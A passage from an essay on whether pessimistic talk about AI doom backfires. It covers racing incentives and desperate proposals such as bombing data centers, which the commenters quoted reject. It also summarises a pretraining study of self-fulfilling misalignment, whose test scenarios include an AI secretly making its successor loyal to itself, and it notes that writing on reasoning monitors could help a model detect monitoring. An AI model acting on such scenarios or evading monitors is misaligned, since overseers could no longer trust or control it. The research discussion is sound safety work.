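People who lose hope in one kind of work can switch to another. One reader of the post reasoned that if alignment was going to fail, the way to avoid catastrophe was to make sure nobody built AGI, and gave government policy a better than even chance of working if people tried it seriously. MIRI later moved its efforts in that direction, although it thought success very unlikely. In a model with only one kind of work, such people would appear to have given up.

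### Races and desperate acts

Talk of doom might also make failure more likely by encouraging developers to race. If somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, a careful developer may want to be first. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival when a careless rival builds it and a 0.2% chance when the careful developer does, building it first adds one bit, which a person who counts dignity points could regard as a contribution.

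But that reasoning depends on believing that someone will build superintelligence, not on believing that it is deadly. Suppose that humanity would have a 90% chance of survival if nobody built it, and that the careful developer's restraint might persuade the others to stop. Staying out then gives humanity a better chance than racing if it has more than about a one in 900 chance of stopping everyone. An optimist who puts survival at 80% if the careful developer builds it and 70% if the rival does would need restraint to have a 50% chance of working. The more deadly people think superintelligence is, the less reason they have to race for it, unless they also believe that nobody can be stopped.

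Governments may not reason this way, which is partly why Yudkowsky was wary of stirring up public fear in 2021. One reader of the 2022 post imagined that a third world war might help, because both sides would destroy each other's data centers and chip factories. Someone replied that a war would more likely lead governments to spend trillions of dollars racing to build AI.

The same discussion contained some desperate proposals. One commenter asked about plans that people had rejected as too risky, and remarked that a cornered rat should always fight. They thought people should break ethical rules for even a one in 100,000 improvement in the odds. Another reader answered that most people who estimate such small gains get even the direction wrong. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and then have almost everybody die anyway, even if it worked. He added that doing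 the bad thing would damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for a miracle.

In *Death and Desperation*, a LessWrong user worried about readers who would not be persuaded. The community encourages people to believe that they can make a difference, and the user feared that "do something" could become a war cry once people thought their families were in danger. Someone who is lonely, depressed and dreams of saving humanity might see bombing a data center as the only hope left. The post had a score of −3 after five votes. One reader then upvoted it because they thought it was important to direct volatile people's energies toward something productive. Someone asked that reader how to do this, and suggested supporting vulnerable members directly or giving them a way to help others.

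Joe Collman raised a similar concern about Ladish's essay. He argued that a plan that does huge damage is much easier to make than one that solves the problem, so an essay that inspires many good plans and a few destructive ones could do harm overall. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but thought that people drawn to destructive plans are usually bad at carrying them out. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect fell far short of its apocalyptic aims, but the attack killed more than a dozen people.

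Collman's asymmetry also applies to Yudkowsky's post, although Yudkowsky spent much of its second half arguing against extreme acts, while Ladish covered the subject in a few lines. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* was harder to defend on this ground because in it he wanted governments to be willing to attack a rogue data center that defied an international agreement. Readers on another forum had to explain that he was proposing a policy for states, not calling for any particular strike, and that a case for strict treaties did not justify individuals acting on their own. A desperate person may still disregard that distinction, although it is clear.

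### Doom in the training data

Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes many stories and arguments about AI systems turning against people. If a model learns from these how people expect an AI to behave, writing about misaligned AI could help produce it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. One model saw ordinary web text. Another saw the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, along with unfavorable portrayals of other intelligent nonhuman beings. Two more saw ordinary text plus about 1% AI-written news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's added documents showed AIs misbehaving,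 and the other's showed them behaving well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned choice. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. About a third covered material the researchers had kept out of the artificial documents, to see whether any effect would spread to that material.

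| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, scenarios without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Extra stories of misbehavior made the model somewhat worse in the situations they described and no worse in others. Stories of good behavior had a much larger effect, which extended to situations they did not describe. The bad stories lowered the model's log-odds of choosing the aligned answer by 0.35 bits and the good ones raised them by 3.0 bits, but these figures don't measure humanity's odds of survival.

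Developers normally give a model further training, called post-training, to make it helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this, the model trained on extra stories of misbehavior chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. But when they added such stories only near the end of the original training, some of the harm lasted. The benefit of stories of good behavior also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

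The comparison with filtered text is the most relevant to writers like Yudkowsky because it concerns what people had already written about AI. Filtering out that writing lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of scenarios and 18 on the other. But the filter also removed neutral and favorable discussion of AI, so the difference does not measure the harm done by pessimists. The artificial documents described AIs doing bad things, and Tice and colleagues did not test essays that say humanity's chances are poor. They also had another AI write the scenarios from texts about AI safety, so a model trained on similar texts may be more likely to recognize the scenarios.

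A model's choice between two written answers may be weak evidence of what it would do with real tools and a long task. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, because training is expensive, and did not use the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on. It is unknown whether a larger system would learn the same expectations and keep them through far more post-training.

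Even if the effect holds for leading systems, it gives pessimists little reason to stay silent. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it lowered average scores on tests of general ability by only two to four percentage points. A developer can add such examples alone, but nobody can persuade everyone on the internet to stop writing about dangerous AI. The case for filtering technical material is stronger, because detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, for example, could help the model detect monitoring.

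### The case for speaking plainly

After one reader mentioned the confusion and concern that MIRI's statements had caused, Bensinger suspected that the reader wanted pessimists to meet a higher standard than optimists before speaking. He replied that high and low estimates of the chance of doom are both factual claims, and that an ideal reasoner would examine them equally closely. He did not want people to censor themselves because their views were alarming.

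The reader replied that they had objected to Yudkowsky announcing an extreme estimate without explaining his reasoning or what had changed his mind, and had not asked for a higher standard. The criticism was fair in April 2022, and it applies equally to an optimist who gives a number without reasons. Another reader had seen a private draft of Yudkowsky's arguments and valued it far more than the post, which they called a rant. Yudkowsky published *AGI ruin* two months after the post.

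Optimism can also cause failure. Suppose the people in the earlier model also stop working when they think survival is at least 95% likely, because the problem seems to be under control. Telling everyone that the chance is 99% would then make them all stop, leaving humanity with a 0.1% chance. One commenter pointed out that falsely saying alignment is easy might attract researchers, but would also reassure AI developers and their supporters that someone else was taking care of the danger. Giving hopeful claims less scrutiny would make such false reassurance more likely.

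Concealment could also have undermined Yudkowsky's own plans, which depended on people trusting one another when an opportunity came. If colleagues had discovered that he withheld a grim estimate to keep them working, they would have wondered what else he had kept from them and would have learned nothing from his encouraging remarks.

Yudkowsky did not entirely follow this principle. One reader said that the post's closing answer, which called everything an April Fool's joke, would be a lie if he really thought things were this desperate. He replied that a lie is meant to deceive, and that nobody is deceived by someone who says he is a teapot. But many readers could not tell whether the April Fool's claim was false, because they did not know what he believed about humanity's chances. Another commenter guessed that he wanted to leave an escape for anyone who needed to dismiss the post. That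 would have been kind to distressed readers, but it made his candor harder to recognize.

Candor can also drive people away. One reader's brother had decided not to worry about AGI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist and found his manner cultish. Someone else replied that far fewer people would have taken the problem seriously without Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky may have had both effects, and the brother was partly reacting to old controversies unrelated to the estimate.

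A person can also give a bleak estimate and still give the reader something to do. The LessWrong author who had argued against retreating to private life drafted the advice they would give newcomers even if they agreed completely with Yudkowsky. In it, the author says that the situation is very bleak and that any one person is unlikely to save the world, but advises anyone who still wants to help to master deep learning, practice reasoning honestly, and perhaps join a training program for alignment researchers, since a breakthrough might one day need their skills. Yudkowsky could have agreed about the odds, but to give the rest of the advice sincerely, he would have needed to believe that he knew what was worth learning.
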